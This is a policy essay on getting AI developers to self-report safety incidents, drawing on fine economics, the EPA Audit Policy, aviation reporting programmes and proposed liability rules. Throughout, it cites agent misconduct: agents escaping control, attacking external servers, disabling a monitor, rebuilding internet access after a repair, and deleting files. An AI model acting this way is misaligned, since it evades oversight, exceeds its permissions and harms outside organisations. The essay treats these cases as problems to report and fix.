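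This argument is weaker for software, because a developer can often repair a fault without anyone noticing. The repair makes its customers safer, but the organisation that the agent misled still doesn't know it was misled, and other developers' systems may have the same fault. Much of the benefit of an AI report therefore goes to people outside the company, and the company has no financial reason to take that benefit into account.

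### When publicity costs more than the fine

Bad publicity may cost a well-known AI developer far more than the fine. In an invented example, the fine is $1 million (also California's maximum for one violation), publicity costs $5 million whether the company reports the problem or someone else exposes it, and a company that stays silent has a 20% chance of being found out. The expected cost of silence is then $1.2 million, while reporting costs $5 million even if the regulator waives the fine.

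| Situation | Expected cost of silence | Cost of reporting, with the fine waived | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% × ($1m + $5m) = $1.2m | $5m | Silence |
| Fine of $20 million | 20% × ($20m + $5m) = $5m | $5m | Equal |
| Chance of discovery of about 83% | 83% × ($1m + $5m) = $5m | $5m | Equal |
| Fine of $10 million and chance of discovery of 40% | 40% × ($10m + $5m) = $6m | $5m | Reporting |
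| Confidential report, with publicity cost of $0.5 million | 20% × ($1m + $5m) = $1.2m | $0.5m | Reporting |

In the starting case, no discount on the fine would make reporting as cheap as silence. The regulator would have to pay the company $3.8 million to do that. Kaplow and Shavell note that rewards for telling the truth could improve their scheme in theory, but that regulators don't offer them in practice. Paying a company for admitting that its agent had broken into somebody's network would also be hard to defend in public.

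A fine just above $20 million would make reporting cheaper than silence, but only if it applies to silence and not to the fault itself. If the regulator charged $20 million either way, reporting would cost $25 million and silence would still cost $5 million, so the higher fine would give the company more reason to hide the fault. *Truth or Consequences* (Livernois and McKenna, 1996) shows that when companies must report their own pollution, lower fines for breaking the standard can, under plausible conditions, lead more of them to comply. A legislature that wants candid reports should therefore set a separate penalty for concealment, much higher than the penalty for the fault.

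European law already allows penalties of this size. In this example, if a company with $10 billion in annual revenue expected to pay the EU's maximum fine for concealing an incident, even a 2% chance of discovery would make silence more expensive than reporting. But companies may expect a fine far below the maximum.

A regulator would find it difficult to raise the chance of discovery to 83% for faults that happen inside a company. The fourth row of the table shows a more practical combination, in which the regulator doubles the chance of discovery and the legislature raises the fine to $10 million.

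Keeping reports confidential is the cheapest change in the example, since it needs neither larger fines nor more inspectors. The regulator could still impose a penalty of up to $0.7 million after a report, and reporting would cost the company no more than silence. A penalty close to that amount would keep the company's incentive to prevent faults nearly as strong as before. But if the company thinks the report has more than about a 16% chance of leaking and causing the full $5 million in damage, silence is cheaper again.

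Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, suggest removing the developer's name from reports that go to rivals and outside experts, but keeping it in reports to the government. They warn that readers may still be able to guess the developer from the tests it describes, which seems likely with so few frontier developers. Confidentiality is also limited when an agent has attacked or misled an organisation, because that organisation needs to know immediately and may choose to speak publicly.

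The example assumes that exposure does no more damage than a voluntary report, but a cover-up often makes a scandal worse. At a 20% chance of discovery, exposure would have to cost the company $24 million, nearly five times as much as a report, for this extra damage alone to make reporting worthwhile. A regulator can widen the difference between the two costs by publicly crediting companies that come forward. SmithKline's executives felt they hadn't received such credit after their recall.

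### Faults that are easy to hide

Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons people stay silent even when the law offers a lower penalty for reporting. The reduction may be too small. People may underestimate the penalty or the chance of discovery, or not realise that they have broken a rule. Others know that nobody is likely to catch them.

The last reason matters most for faults inside an AI company, because the chance of discovery varies so much. If the fine for a discovered fault is $1 million, a regulator that assumes a 20% chance of discovery might set the penalty for a reported fault at $200,000. A company whose agent attacked an outside server may expect a 50% chance of discovery, which makes the average cost of silence $500,000, so it will report. A company whose agent disabled a monitor in a closed test may expect a 2% chance, which makes the average cost only $20,000, so it has no reason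 to report. The regulator would mostly receive reports of faults that were likely to become known anyway.

The discount should therefore be larger when the regulator is less likely to find the fault. With a fine of $1 million, Kaplow and Shavell's formula reduces the penalty by $980,000 when the chance of detection is 2% and by $100,000 when it is 90%. They apply the same reasoning to criminals, who should get a large reduction for confessing if the police have little evidence and a small one if the police have already built a case. A developer that reports after the victim has announced the attack should likewise get little credit for the report, though it may still deserve some for helping with the investigation.

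A reward can also depend on how soon a company reports. In a model that the business school ESMT Berlin describes, the regulator inspects periodically and pays a subsidy to a company that reports a violation between inspections. The subsidy is highest just after an inspection and falls every day until it reaches zero at the next one. The rate of decline matches what the company could gain by waiting, so it never benefits from delay. A regulator that didn't want to pay subsidies could reduce fines on a similar schedule, with the largest reduction for a report on the first day. The schedule would need to start when the fault happened or when the company's records first showed it, because a company could delay concluding that a fault had occurred.

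### The earlier decision whether to look

A company can report only what it has found, and finding a fault can be expensive. The Coors Brewing Company spent heavily on an environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that beer spilled during manufacturing was causing illegal ethanol emissions. After Coors disclosed the results, the state health department sought more than $1 million in fines, although Pfaff and Sanchirico say the department would never have known of the violations without the review. Other companies could conclude from this case that it is safer not to look for violations.

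Pfaff and Sanchirico show why an ordinary fine can discourage a company from investigating itself. An internal audit leaves documents and employees who know what it found, so the regulator is more likely to discover the problem. In one of their examples, the chance of discovery is 30% if the company has investigated and 15% if it hasn't.

Suppose a fault will cause $3 million of harm and would cost $2 million to fix, and the regulator sets the fine at $10 million. A company that has investigated and found the fault has a 30% chance of being fined, so its expected fine is $3 million, equal to the harm. The repair costs less than that, so the company fixes the fault.

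A company that has never looked for safety problems faces an expected fine of $1.5 million. If it investigated, it would pay for the audit and then spend $2 million on the repair. It is better off not knowing, even if the audit is free, and the public suffers $3 million of harm that a $2 million repair could have prevented. If the repair would cost $4 million, the company wouldn't make it, and the audit would only double its expected fine.

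Their remedy is a larger fine for companies that failed to investigate. If that fine is $20 million, ignorance also has an expected cost of $3 million. The company then gains from an audit if it costs less than $1 million, which is exactly when the audit is worthwhile for society. Forgiving everything an audit reveals, by contrast, would weaken the reason to prevent faults. Guerrero and Innes found that in American states, limited protections for self-audits tended to reduce pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it.

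Criminal law often punishes a company more severely if it knew about the harm. Pfaff and Sanchirico instead propose an extra fine for ignorance of any harm that the company would have fixed if it had known. If an AI developer said it didn't know its agents were probing another company's servers, the regulator would ask whether a reasonable search of the logs would have revealed the problem and whether it would have been worth fixing. If so, the developer would pay a larger fine for not knowing.

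A regulator often can't see how hard a company looked for its own violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest using the way a violation came to light as a clue. In their example, 70% of the violations that the regulator discovers at companies that investigated come with revealing internal documents, compared with 20% at companies that didn't. The regulator could therefore charge one and a third times the harm when it finds such documents and eight times the harm when it doesn't. (Their text gives the first figure as one third, but their equations require one and a third.) On average, companies of both kinds then pay an amount equal to the harm. A paper trail would lower a company's fine, rather than count against it as is usually feared. The approach assumes that the regulator has reliable statistics on how violations come to light, which nobody has for AI.

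The law could instead impose a duty to monitor, which would let a regulator penalise a company for not looking, whatever a search would have found. Pfaff and Sanchirico trace a closely related idea to the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen, who in 1994 examined how criminal liability for employees' acts affects a company's incentive to monitor them. Monitoring may prevent some crimes, but it also produces evidence of others for which the company is liable. Arlen proposed making the fine depend on how much the company had monitored. In 1997 she and Reinier Kraakman extended the analysis to environmental harm and considered rules that impose duties directly.

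Frontier AI needs a duty to test alongside the duty to report, because a developer that never reads its agents' transcripts may never discover anything that starts a reporting deadline. Kolt and colleagues also warn that legally requiring developers to disclose safety test results could deter some of them from testing rigorously. OpenAI's proposal that California require monitoring during training and evaluation would partly meet this need.

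The duty would have to be specific. A rule that said only "monitor your agents" would let a company comply by running a crude filter that finds nothing. A useful rule would specify which kinds of run the company must search, what it must search for and how soon, and would require it to record its method and results. Compliance is easier to check in AI than in many industries because searches of computer records leave records of their own, as Anthropic's did.

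### Conflicts of interest inside the company

The calculations so far treat the company as one person, although an engineer usually finds the fault, a manager decides whether to pass it on, lawyers advise on the report, and shareholders pay most of the fine.

In the table, a confidential report costs the company $0.5 million and silence costs it $1.2 million, so the company should report. But suppose the product manager would lose a $100,000 bonus if the investigation delayed a launch. If she says nothing and the fault is discovered, she will lose her job, which would cost her $300,000. At a 20% chance of discovery, her expected loss from silence is $60,000, less than the bonus, so she keeps quiet and costs the company $700,000 on average.

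The company can encourage reporting by protecting the bonus of anyone who reports a fault, or by making concealment a ground for taking back bonuses already paid. It can also let engineers report directly to a compliance team outside their manager's control. Braithwaite's proposed criminal penalty for a compliance director who stays silent serves the same purpose higher in the company.

Angelucci and Han, who study corporate crime, point out that schemes for companies that report wrongdoing often also shield the employees involved from personal penalties. This may be necessary to get their cooperation, but a manager who can expect protection even after hiding a fault has less reason to speak up early. They add that schemes for employees who report are rare and have no systematic way of dealing with the company's penalty. An AI engineer who goes to the regulator may therefore be protected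 herself but expose her employer to the full fine, which gives her colleagues a reason to discourage her.

Lawyers and safety staff may also disagree over what to write down. A detailed account of a fault helps engineers repair it, but it could become evidence in a lawsuit. A company that discusses sensitive matters only by telephone may protect itself in court but later repeat the fault because nobody recorded its cause.

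Conflicts inside the company can also make silence riskier. If thirty people know about a fault, and each has an independent 2% chance of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one will is about 45%. Managers who assume a fault will stay secret because outsiders couldn't detect it may be overlooking the risk that their own staff will disclose it.

### Rivals, investors and the next case

The cost of publicity depends partly on what other companies do. Kolt and colleagues note that developers may be reluctant to report without assurance that their competitors will face the same business risk. Suppose publicity costs a developer $5 million if it is the only one to report but $1 million if all its rivals report similar faults, while silence still has an expected cost of $1.2 million. Each company then does better by doing what all the others do, so either reporting or silence can last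 once every company has adopted it.

A mandatory rule can get companies to report, provided they expect the regulator to enforce it against all of them. Kolt and colleagues suggest two voluntary methods. Developers could pay a deposit and get it back in instalments as they take part in good faith, and only those that contributed safety information would receive it from the others. The disclosures of 2026 are consistent with this reasoning, since Anthropic, Google and Meta all came forward after OpenAI had received the worst publicity. But OpenAI's case also showed them what to look for and made outside discovery more likely, so nobody can say how much sharing the embarrassment mattered.

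Investors' losses can be far larger than the other sums involved. If a developer is worth $500 billion and expects a report to reduce its value by 0.1%, the report costs its shareholders $500 million. A company is probably most tempted to wait just before it raises money. But investors also dislike finding out that managers misled them, and they may sue. When the fine is tiny compared with these losses, a company with a 20% chance of discovery should report if exposure would cost more than five times as much as a voluntary report. In this example, a 0.6% fall in the company's value after exposure would be enough.

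The company will also deal with the same regulator again. In the starting case, if the discovery of a concealed fault led to ten years of closer inspection at $2 million a year, the expected cost of silence would rise from $1.2 million to $5.2 million, slightly more than the $5 million cost of reporting. The threat of closer inspection encourages reporting only if companies that report are spared it, which will not happen if the regulator treats every report as a sign of a bad company.

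A regulator also has its own reputation to protect. After Colorado pursued Coors, the next company would have had less reason to trust a promise of leniency from the same department. Pfaff and Sanchirico describe a similar temptation with inspections. An agency may save money this year by skipping the audits it has threatened, but companies will notice and have less reason to report next year.

Financial incentives don't fully explain whether a company reports its own problems. Livernois and McKenna start from evidence that a surprisingly large share of companies obey pollution standards even though the expected penalties are low. Some AI developers will likewise report faults that nobody else would have found. A regulator should welcome this, but a company's willingness to report could change with its management or finances, so the rules have to work without it.

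### Harm too large for any fine

Kaplow and Shavell's analysis assumes that the maximum fine is at least as large as the harm, which isn't true of the worst AI accidents. In California, for example, the threshold for catastrophic property damage is a thousand times the maximum fine. Lawsuits could increase what a company owes, but it can't pay more than it owns. If a fault could cause $2 trillion of damage and the company is worth $500 billion, its owners would lose at most a quarter as much as the public.

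Another problem is that Kaplow and Shavell's model treats the penalty as a price. The penalty makes people take the harm they cause into account, and causing harm is acceptable if the benefit is greater. That may suit a small spill, but a developer that has found signs that its AI model could escape control should not be free to pay a charge and continue. For such faults, the regulator needs the power to stop a test or restrict a model as soon as it has the report, and the company needs to know that confessing won't exempt it from these measures.

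Personal penalties can influence managers when fines can't. Kaplow and Shavell argue that the threat of prison for people who fail to report makes self-reporting work better, and that it places little burden on society if it persuades everyone to come forward. They also warn that if investigators sometimes make mistakes and every guilty person has already confessed, the only people left to punish for silence are innocent. An engineer who misread an ambiguous log could look much like one who hid a disaster. Criminal penalties should therefore require proof that the person knew about the danger and deliberately concealed it, and honest failures to find a danger should fall under the company's duty to monitor.

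## Protections offered in return for reporting

A company that reports a fault may lose more from lawsuits or bad publicity than from fines, so governments can offer protections beyond lower fines. Laws and agencies use five in all, often in combination, and people tend to call any mixture of them a safe harbour. Each removes a different reason not to report, and each has a different drawback for the public.

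| Protection | What it encourages | What accountability it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Lower fines | Reports of faults for which the regulator could fine the company | Part of the punishment, and some of the incentive to prevent the fault |
| Immunity from prosecution | Reports of conduct that might be a crime | A public trial and the deterrent effect of a conviction |
| Confidentiality | Detailed reports, including near misses that would embarrass the company | Public scrutiny; customers and people affected may never learn of the fault |
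| Limits on using a report in private lawsuits | Frank written analysis of what went wrong | Evidence that injured people may need to win compensation |
| Protection for the employee who reports | Reports of an employee's own mistakes, or of faults that managers would rather hide | The employer's power to discipline the person who made the mistake, if the protection extends that far |

A company can have one of these protections without the others. If a regulator waives a fine, a victim can still sue, and a prosecutor who has other evidence can still bring a case even when the company's report is confidential.

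Protecting employees who report somebody else's conduct is fairly easy to justify. ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* reports that the state's SB 53, for example, protects whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks from frontier models. The law's special protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who reads a worrying log may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Protecting people who report their own errors is harder to justify, and aviation has the most experience of doing so.

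### The Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for self-reported violations since 1996 under its Audit Policy, which it revised in 2000. An EPA fine normally has two parts. One recovers the money that the company saved by breaking the rule, and the other, the gravity-based part, reflects how serious the violation was. The EPA waives the whole gravity-based part if the company meets nine conditions:

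1. The company found the violation through an audit or a compliance management system.
2. No law, permit or court order required the monitoring that revealed it.
3. The company told the EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery.
4. It did so before an inspection, a lawsuit or a whistleblower's report would have brought the violation to light.
5. It corrected the violation, normally within 60 days of discovery, and repaired any harm.
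6. It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
7. The same or a closely related violation had not occurred at that facility within three years, or as part of a pattern across the company's facilities within five.
8. The violation caused no serious harm or imminent danger, and did not break a court order or settlement.
9. The company cooperated and gave the EPA the information it needed.

A company that meets every condition except the first gets 75% off the gravity-based part of the fine. Suppose a $1 million fine includes $300,000 that the company saved by postponing a repair. The company would pay $300,000 if it met all nine conditions, or $475,000 if it missed only the first because an employee noticed the violation by chance. The EPA can waive the savings portion when it is insignificant. Otherwise the company must pay it, so it can't profit by breaking the rule and reporting the violation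 later.

The EPA also agrees not to recommend prosecution of a company that meets the conditions, even if it found the violation by chance, but the Justice Department makes the final decision. The EPA can still recommend charges against individuals, and a company loses the benefit if its senior managers took part in the violation or its management condoned hiding violations. The policy does not protect companies from private lawsuits, and the EPA has consistently opposed state laws that let companies keep their environmental audits out of court.

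The 21 days begin when any officer, employee or agent of the company has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation has or may have occurred. This test is much like New York's test for AI incidents.

In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the policy if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement measures, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Regulators tend to inspect the places they suspect, so some of the inspected facilities may simply have had more to disclose. The link with enforcement still fits the economic argument that a discount on the fine attracts few reports unless companies think someone might catch them.

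Their next article, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), found that regulators shifted inspections away from facilities that had disclosed violations. This risked rewarding companies for disclosing small violations to keep inspectors out. But the facilities that disclosed improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, so Toffel and Short concluded that they had earned the lighter treatment. Because facilities chose whether to disclose, the study is better evidence that companies that self-report are trying to comply than that the discount made them try.

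In *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007), Sarah Stafford also found in data on hazardous waste that disclosure reduced later inspections, but facilities with poor records benefited more than those with good ones. She warned that companies might disclose strategically to reduce enforcement. The EPA came to doubt the value of many reports, saying in its budget request for 2013 that most violations disclosed under the policy were outside its highest enforcement priorities. This agrees with Pfaff and Sanchirico's finding that the disclosed violations were typically minor. In 2015, the EPA moved disclosures to an online system that resolves the most routine ones automatically.

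The Audit Policy seems to work reasonably well for companies that already want to comply and for modest faults. It offers much weaker evidence that reduced penalties will lead companies to report the violations they most want to hide.

### Three reporting programmes in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

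The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting people to report near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. The FAA later added one programme for airline employees and another for the companies themselves.

| | NASA's reporting system | Employee programme | Company programme |
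|---|---|---|---|
| Official name | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Aviation Safety Action Program | Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program |
| Who reports | Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others | Employees of a participating airline | Airlines and other certified companies |
| Who receives the report | NASA | A committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the union | The FAA office that oversees the company |
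| Deadline | 10 days, to qualify for protection | Set by each agreement, often about a day | At once, with a written report within 10 working days |
| Protection | No fine or suspension, though the FAA can still record a violation | No FAA penalty, and the airline can't use the report for discipline | A letter of correction instead of a fine |
| Main exclusions | Accidents, crimes, deliberate acts, lack of competence, or a violation in the previous five years | Intentional disregard for safety, crimes, drugs, alcohol and falsified reports | Deliberate violations, and those the FAA had already discovered |

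NASA's system depends on making the reporter unidentifiable. An analyst may call the reporter with questions before NASA removes the names and returns the identifying part of the form, stamped with the date. The reporter keeps this as proof of having reported, which protects them from a penalty if the FAA discovers the violation another way. NASA doesn't anonymise reports of accidents or crimes, and it passes them to the authorities.

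NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has sent thousands of alerts about hazards such as confusing charts and runway markings. NASA warns against using the number of reports to estimate how often a problem occurs, because people choose whether to report and some do so mainly for protection from penalties. NASA also can't order anyone to fix a hazard.

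The employee programme connects reports to repairs more directly. The committee decides by consensus whether to accept each report, and can require retraining or recommend a change at the airline. An employee who refuses the retraining loses the protection. By giving up punishment, the FAA learns about errors that no inspector could have seen, such as two pilots alone in a cockpit setting the wrong altitude and then correcting it.

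Employees have to believe that the protection is real. American Airlines' programme for pilots lapsed in late 2008 because the company and the union could not agree on how to protect pilots who filed reports from being disciplined. The Transportation Department's inspector general criticised the FAA's side of the programme the following year. Unclear guidance, for example on whether the programme should cover accidents, had left room for abuse. The airlines were learning from the reports, but the FAA, which had given up its penalties, was learning much less than it could because it was not collecting enough of the airlines' data to find national trends.

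The clearest failure happened in the company programme, which requires a company to stop a violation as soon as it finds it. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for fuselage cracks in 46 Boeing 737s. It flew them on another 1,451 flights before finishing the inspections, which found cracks in several of the aircraft. The FAA's supervising inspector accepted the disclosure anyway. The flights became a public scandal only after two other FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress. The FAA then proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

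The overall effect of these programmes is hard to measure. The FAA says the risk of death in American commercial aviation fell by 83% in the decade to 2008, and it credits joint work by airlines, unions and officials that drew partly on voluntary reports. But airlines also installed better terrain warnings in those years, and nearly every large American airline has an employee reporting programme, so there are few without one to compare them with. There is strong evidence that protection encourages reporting, but the evidence that reporting prevents crashes consists mainly of individual hazards that were reported and then fixed.

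An AI scheme could separate individual reports from company reports, as the aviation programmes do. An engineer who misconfigured a test could report the mistake to a body with no power to punish, as pilots report to NASA, while the company would report the agent's escape to the regulator. Anonymity would be much weaker than in aviation, though, because there are so few frontier developers.

### Reports as evidence in lawsuits

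None of the aviation programmes reliably keeps a report out of court. After an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, killed 159 people in 1995, a federal court in Florida gave the airline's employee reports limited protection, partly because pilots might otherwise stop making them. But in 2008 a federal court in Kentucky ruled that Comair could not withhold its employee reports from families suing over a crash in Lexington, where a flight had taken off from the wrong runway and 49 people had died. Congress had protected such reports from release by the FAA, but had not made them privileged in private lawsuits.

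AI developers could face the same uncertainty. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so a journalist cannot get a report from the state, but the exemption does not by itself stop a court from ordering the developer to hand over its own copy.

A more precise rule would separate facts from analysis. American law does this for the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. Nobody can use the board's final accident report, including its finding of probable cause, as evidence in a suit for damages, but its investigators' factual reports are admissible. For AI, a legislature could protect the developer's written analysis of why an agent misbehaved while keeping the logs, the model version, the agent's instructions and the dates available to victims. A company would then have less reason to discuss causes only by telephone. A victim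 might have to pay an expert to repeat the analysis, which is a real burden but a much smaller one than losing the logs. The rule would also have to stop companies from labelling ordinary records as analysis.

Protection for the act of reporting is narrower still. The liability section of the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, found in the U.S. Code's *Cybersecurity* (2024), shields companies that monitor their systems and share information about digital threats under the Act's rules. If a developer shares technical details of an attack by its own AI agent, the Act can protect it from a claim that sharing them was unlawful, but the victim can still sue over the attack. In 2026, Congress was renewing the Act for only short periods. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*, a stopgap passed in September extended the Act only until early December.

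There are similar doubts about Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse through which AI developers and other companies can share software vulnerabilities that AI has found. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that companies will hesitate to share vulnerabilities and information about how their models behave if doing so exposes them to lawsuits, antitrust claims or reputational damage. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies considering such schemes to check how each handles liability and confidentiality.

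### Proposals for AI developers

Kolt and colleagues suggest a safe harbour, modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation, that would protect developers from "legal liability arising from participation in the reporting framework". On a narrow reading, this means reporting could not leave a developer worse off. For instance, nobody could sue it for revealing a customer's confidential data in the report. On a broad reading, the developer would also escape liability for the fault it reported. Victims would lose almost nothing under the narrow reading but could lose their whole claim under the broad one. Kolt and colleagues also want legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and independent, regulator-approved auditors to help detect it.

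GovAI recommends that governments pilot safe harbours for candid, early reporting, alongside mandatory reporting. The duty to report makes the safe harbour less risky for the public, because a company that doesn't report is still breaking the law. Since companies must report anyway, the protection is probably best understood as a reward for the quality of the report. The law can require a report within 72 hours, but it can't easily force a company to include the most damaging log or an honest guess about the cause.

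A pilot would be most useful if the regulator decided beforehand what to measure. It could measure how serious the reported faults were, how long after the event developers reported them, and what share of the serious faults outsiders found before the developer reported them. These would be better measures than the total number of reports, since the Audit Policy attracted many minor ones.

Some of the Audit Policy's conditions would transfer well to AI. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about its model's false murder tip nine days after finding it, well within the policy's 21-day deadline. OpenAI, however, could hardly have claimed to have discovered the July attack independently, because Hugging Face had announced it four days before OpenAI realised that the agents were its own. If the escape of 26 May had counted as a violation in itself, the EPA's definition of discovery would probably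 have given OpenAI until 16 June to report it, 23 days before the attack began.

An AI regulator would need to rewrite two of the EPA's conditions. The EPA gives no discount for violations found through legally required monitoring. If the law made AI developers search their agents' records, as it probably should, that condition would exclude nearly everything they found. The regulator could instead require the developer to have searched at least as thoroughly as the law demanded. The condition on repeat violations could penalise companies for searching thoroughly. Anthropic's search of its old records, for example, found several related breaches. A regulator should treat faults found in one search as one disclosure, and apply the repeat rule only to faults that occur after the company has promised a repair.

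A safe harbour also gives developers little reason to report if they would face little liability without it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, have argued that existing liability law works better than new rules, but existing law may not cover some acts by AI agents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself. The law professor Gabriel Weil told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

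Congress may make AI companies more liable for harm their models cause. *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026) describes a bipartisan push on 30 September for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, Stanciuc reports, and Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Stricter liability would give companies more reason to hide safety problems, but it would also let Congress offer substantial protection in exchange for reporting them. It would make sense to write that safe harbour into the same bill as the liability.

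Prosecutors could offer protections without Congress. The Justice Department announced a task force on AI on 5 November 2026, which will develop guidance on prosecutions and on evaluating compliance measures, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The department already has a model in its policy on corporate crime, which its Criminal Division revised in May 2025. Under that policy, prosecutors decline to charge a company that voluntarily discloses misconduct, cooperates fully and corrects the misconduct promptly, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its profits from the misconduct and compensate victims.

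### The task force's advice of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, discussed limiting legal liability for cybersecurity incidents. News reports disagreed about who would benefit. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic account of a Bloomberg report, cites an unnamed official who said agencies had been urged to limit liability for 12 months, and perhaps longer. It says the aim was to get AI companies to report serious incidents, and calls this a change from the task force's warning to developers a month earlier.

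CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, citing an administration spokesperson, describes two separate subjects: national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, and ways to encourage critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* reports that the task force encouraged regulators not to take enforcement action against companies that suffer cyberattacks because AI has overwhelmed their defences. Geller quotes the task force as referring to organisations "that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place".

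Those words describe a victim of an attack. A direct quotation is better evidence than a second-hand account of an anonymous official's explanation, and the spokesperson's statement supports it. The relief therefore appears to be for companies attacked with AI, and neither the quotation nor the statement extends it to developers whose models cause incidents. The two versions may have been mixed up because an AI company can also be a victim. In a case like the July attack, Hugging Face might benefit from the advice, but OpenAI would have no claim to relief for what its agents did.

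The advice offers only limited relief because the task force can encourage agencies but cannot waive their laws. Its advice to federal regulators also does not bind state attorneys general or customers who sue because a bank lost their data.

Protecting organisations that report attacks by AI agents could indirectly encourage developers to report too. The organisations attacked often hold evidence that the developer lacks, but some keep quiet because their own regulator might fine them for weak security. If more of them reported, developers would be less able to count on their silence and would have a good reason to report first.

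### Negligence, victims and the conditions for relief

Suppose a developer skips a basic precaution, its agent deletes a hospital's appointment records, and the developer reports the incident the next day. Under a broad safe harbour, the regulator waives the fine, keeps the report secret and bars it from court. The hospital then bears the cost of the developer's negligence, which it can't prove. Other developers learn that they can skip the precaution as long as they report incidents quickly. The advice of November 2026 is open to a similar objection, because a company that had neglected its security for years might claim that AI had overwhelmed reasonable protections.

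In Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation* (2026), Robert Knake, a former White House cybersecurity official, proposes a liability protection that excludes negligent companies. Software makers would be protected if they had taken basic steps, such as using the most current version of an open-source package known to be secure, and liable if they had not. The computer scientist James Mickens thought this might be harder to carry out than to describe, because AI changes the threats that companies face. A fixed list of precautions would soon be out of date, so a regulator could begin with the federal practices of October 2026, such as defined limits for each agent and logs that the agent cannot alter, and revise the list every year.

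Defenders of safe harbours also have an answer on behalf of victims. If a victim has only a 20% chance of learning what happened, then out of five hospitals with deleted records, four may never find out who was responsible. They would be better off with a report and somewhat weaker legal rights than with full rights against an unknown company. But this works only if the hospital hears about the report, and if the developer has to earn its protection:

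| Condition | Test | Consequence of failing it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The developer told the regulator by the legal deadline and told the victim immediately | A smaller reduction for each day of delay, and none once outsiders have identified the developer |
| Completeness | The report included all relevant logs and known facts, and the developer corrected it as it learned more | Full penalty for the fault, plus a separate penalty for anything deliberately left out |
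| Repair | The regulator confirmed that the fault had gone from every version in use | The regulator withdraws the reduction |
| Compensation | The developer paid the victim's direct losses and preserved the evidence | No reduction, and the victim can use the whole report in court |

Relief should be provisional until the regulator has checked the repair. When Southwest reported its missed inspections, it said it had dealt with the problem, but it was still flying the uninspected aircraft. An AI developer might similarly announce a fix while some customers were still running the old version.

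Compensating victims is the hardest condition to reconcile with encouraging developers to report. If the hospital's losses are $5 million and the developer has a 20% chance of being caught, it would pay an average of $1 million in compensation by staying silent and the full $5 million by reporting. As with the cost of publicity, waiving the fine would not make up the difference unless the penalty for concealment were large. A legislature that wants victims compensated must set a large penalty or accept that developers will hide some of their most expensive faults. Paying victims partly from an industry fund would reduce the cost to the developer that reports, but careful companies would then subsidise careless ones.

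Developers also need to predict whether they will qualify for protection. If officials can refuse it over any small omission, a cautious lawyer will advise the company to say as little as possible. The regulator could let a company ask confidentially, before giving its name, whether a type of fault qualifies. It could also excuse honest errors that the company corrects within a few days.

If an agency offers protection for 12 months and a developer reports in the eleventh, the investigation will probably outlast the offer. The developer needs to know that the terms in force when it reported will still apply when the agency decides the case, even under a new administration. A pilot scheme should guarantee this in a binding rule, because officials could withdraw a policy statement after the company has handed over the evidence.

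## Writing a plan to fix the problem

In July 2026 OpenAI's security staff rebuilt the internal software service that agents had turned into a message board. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and agents used it to reach the internet again about 47 hours later. The repair had closed only the routes that the staff knew about.

A remediation plan should make a company less likely to restart testing too soon, because the company has to write down what caused the fault, where else it might exist and what result would show that the repair works. These questions take time to answer, and a company that loses money every day that testing is paused is tempted to skip them.

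### The parts of a plan

A sound plan has nine parts. The table applies them to the coding agent described earlier, which sometimes lost its rule against deleting files when the product shortened the agent's instructions. The middle column shows wording that would not commit the company to anything.

| Part | Empty version | Version that somebody can check |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate containment | "We have taken steps to limit the issue" | Turn off deletion on long jobs for every customer within two days |
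| Cause | "The agent made an error" | Shortening the instructions removed the rule in 3 of 40 reruns, and nothing else enforced it |
| Search for the same fault elsewhere | "We are reviewing other products" | Test every safety rule in the four products that shorten instructions, and search a year of logs for unapproved deletions |
| Permanent repair | "Retrain staff and improve the model" | Enforce the limit through file permissions in every version still in use |
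| Responsible person | "The safety team" | A named manager who can delay a release |
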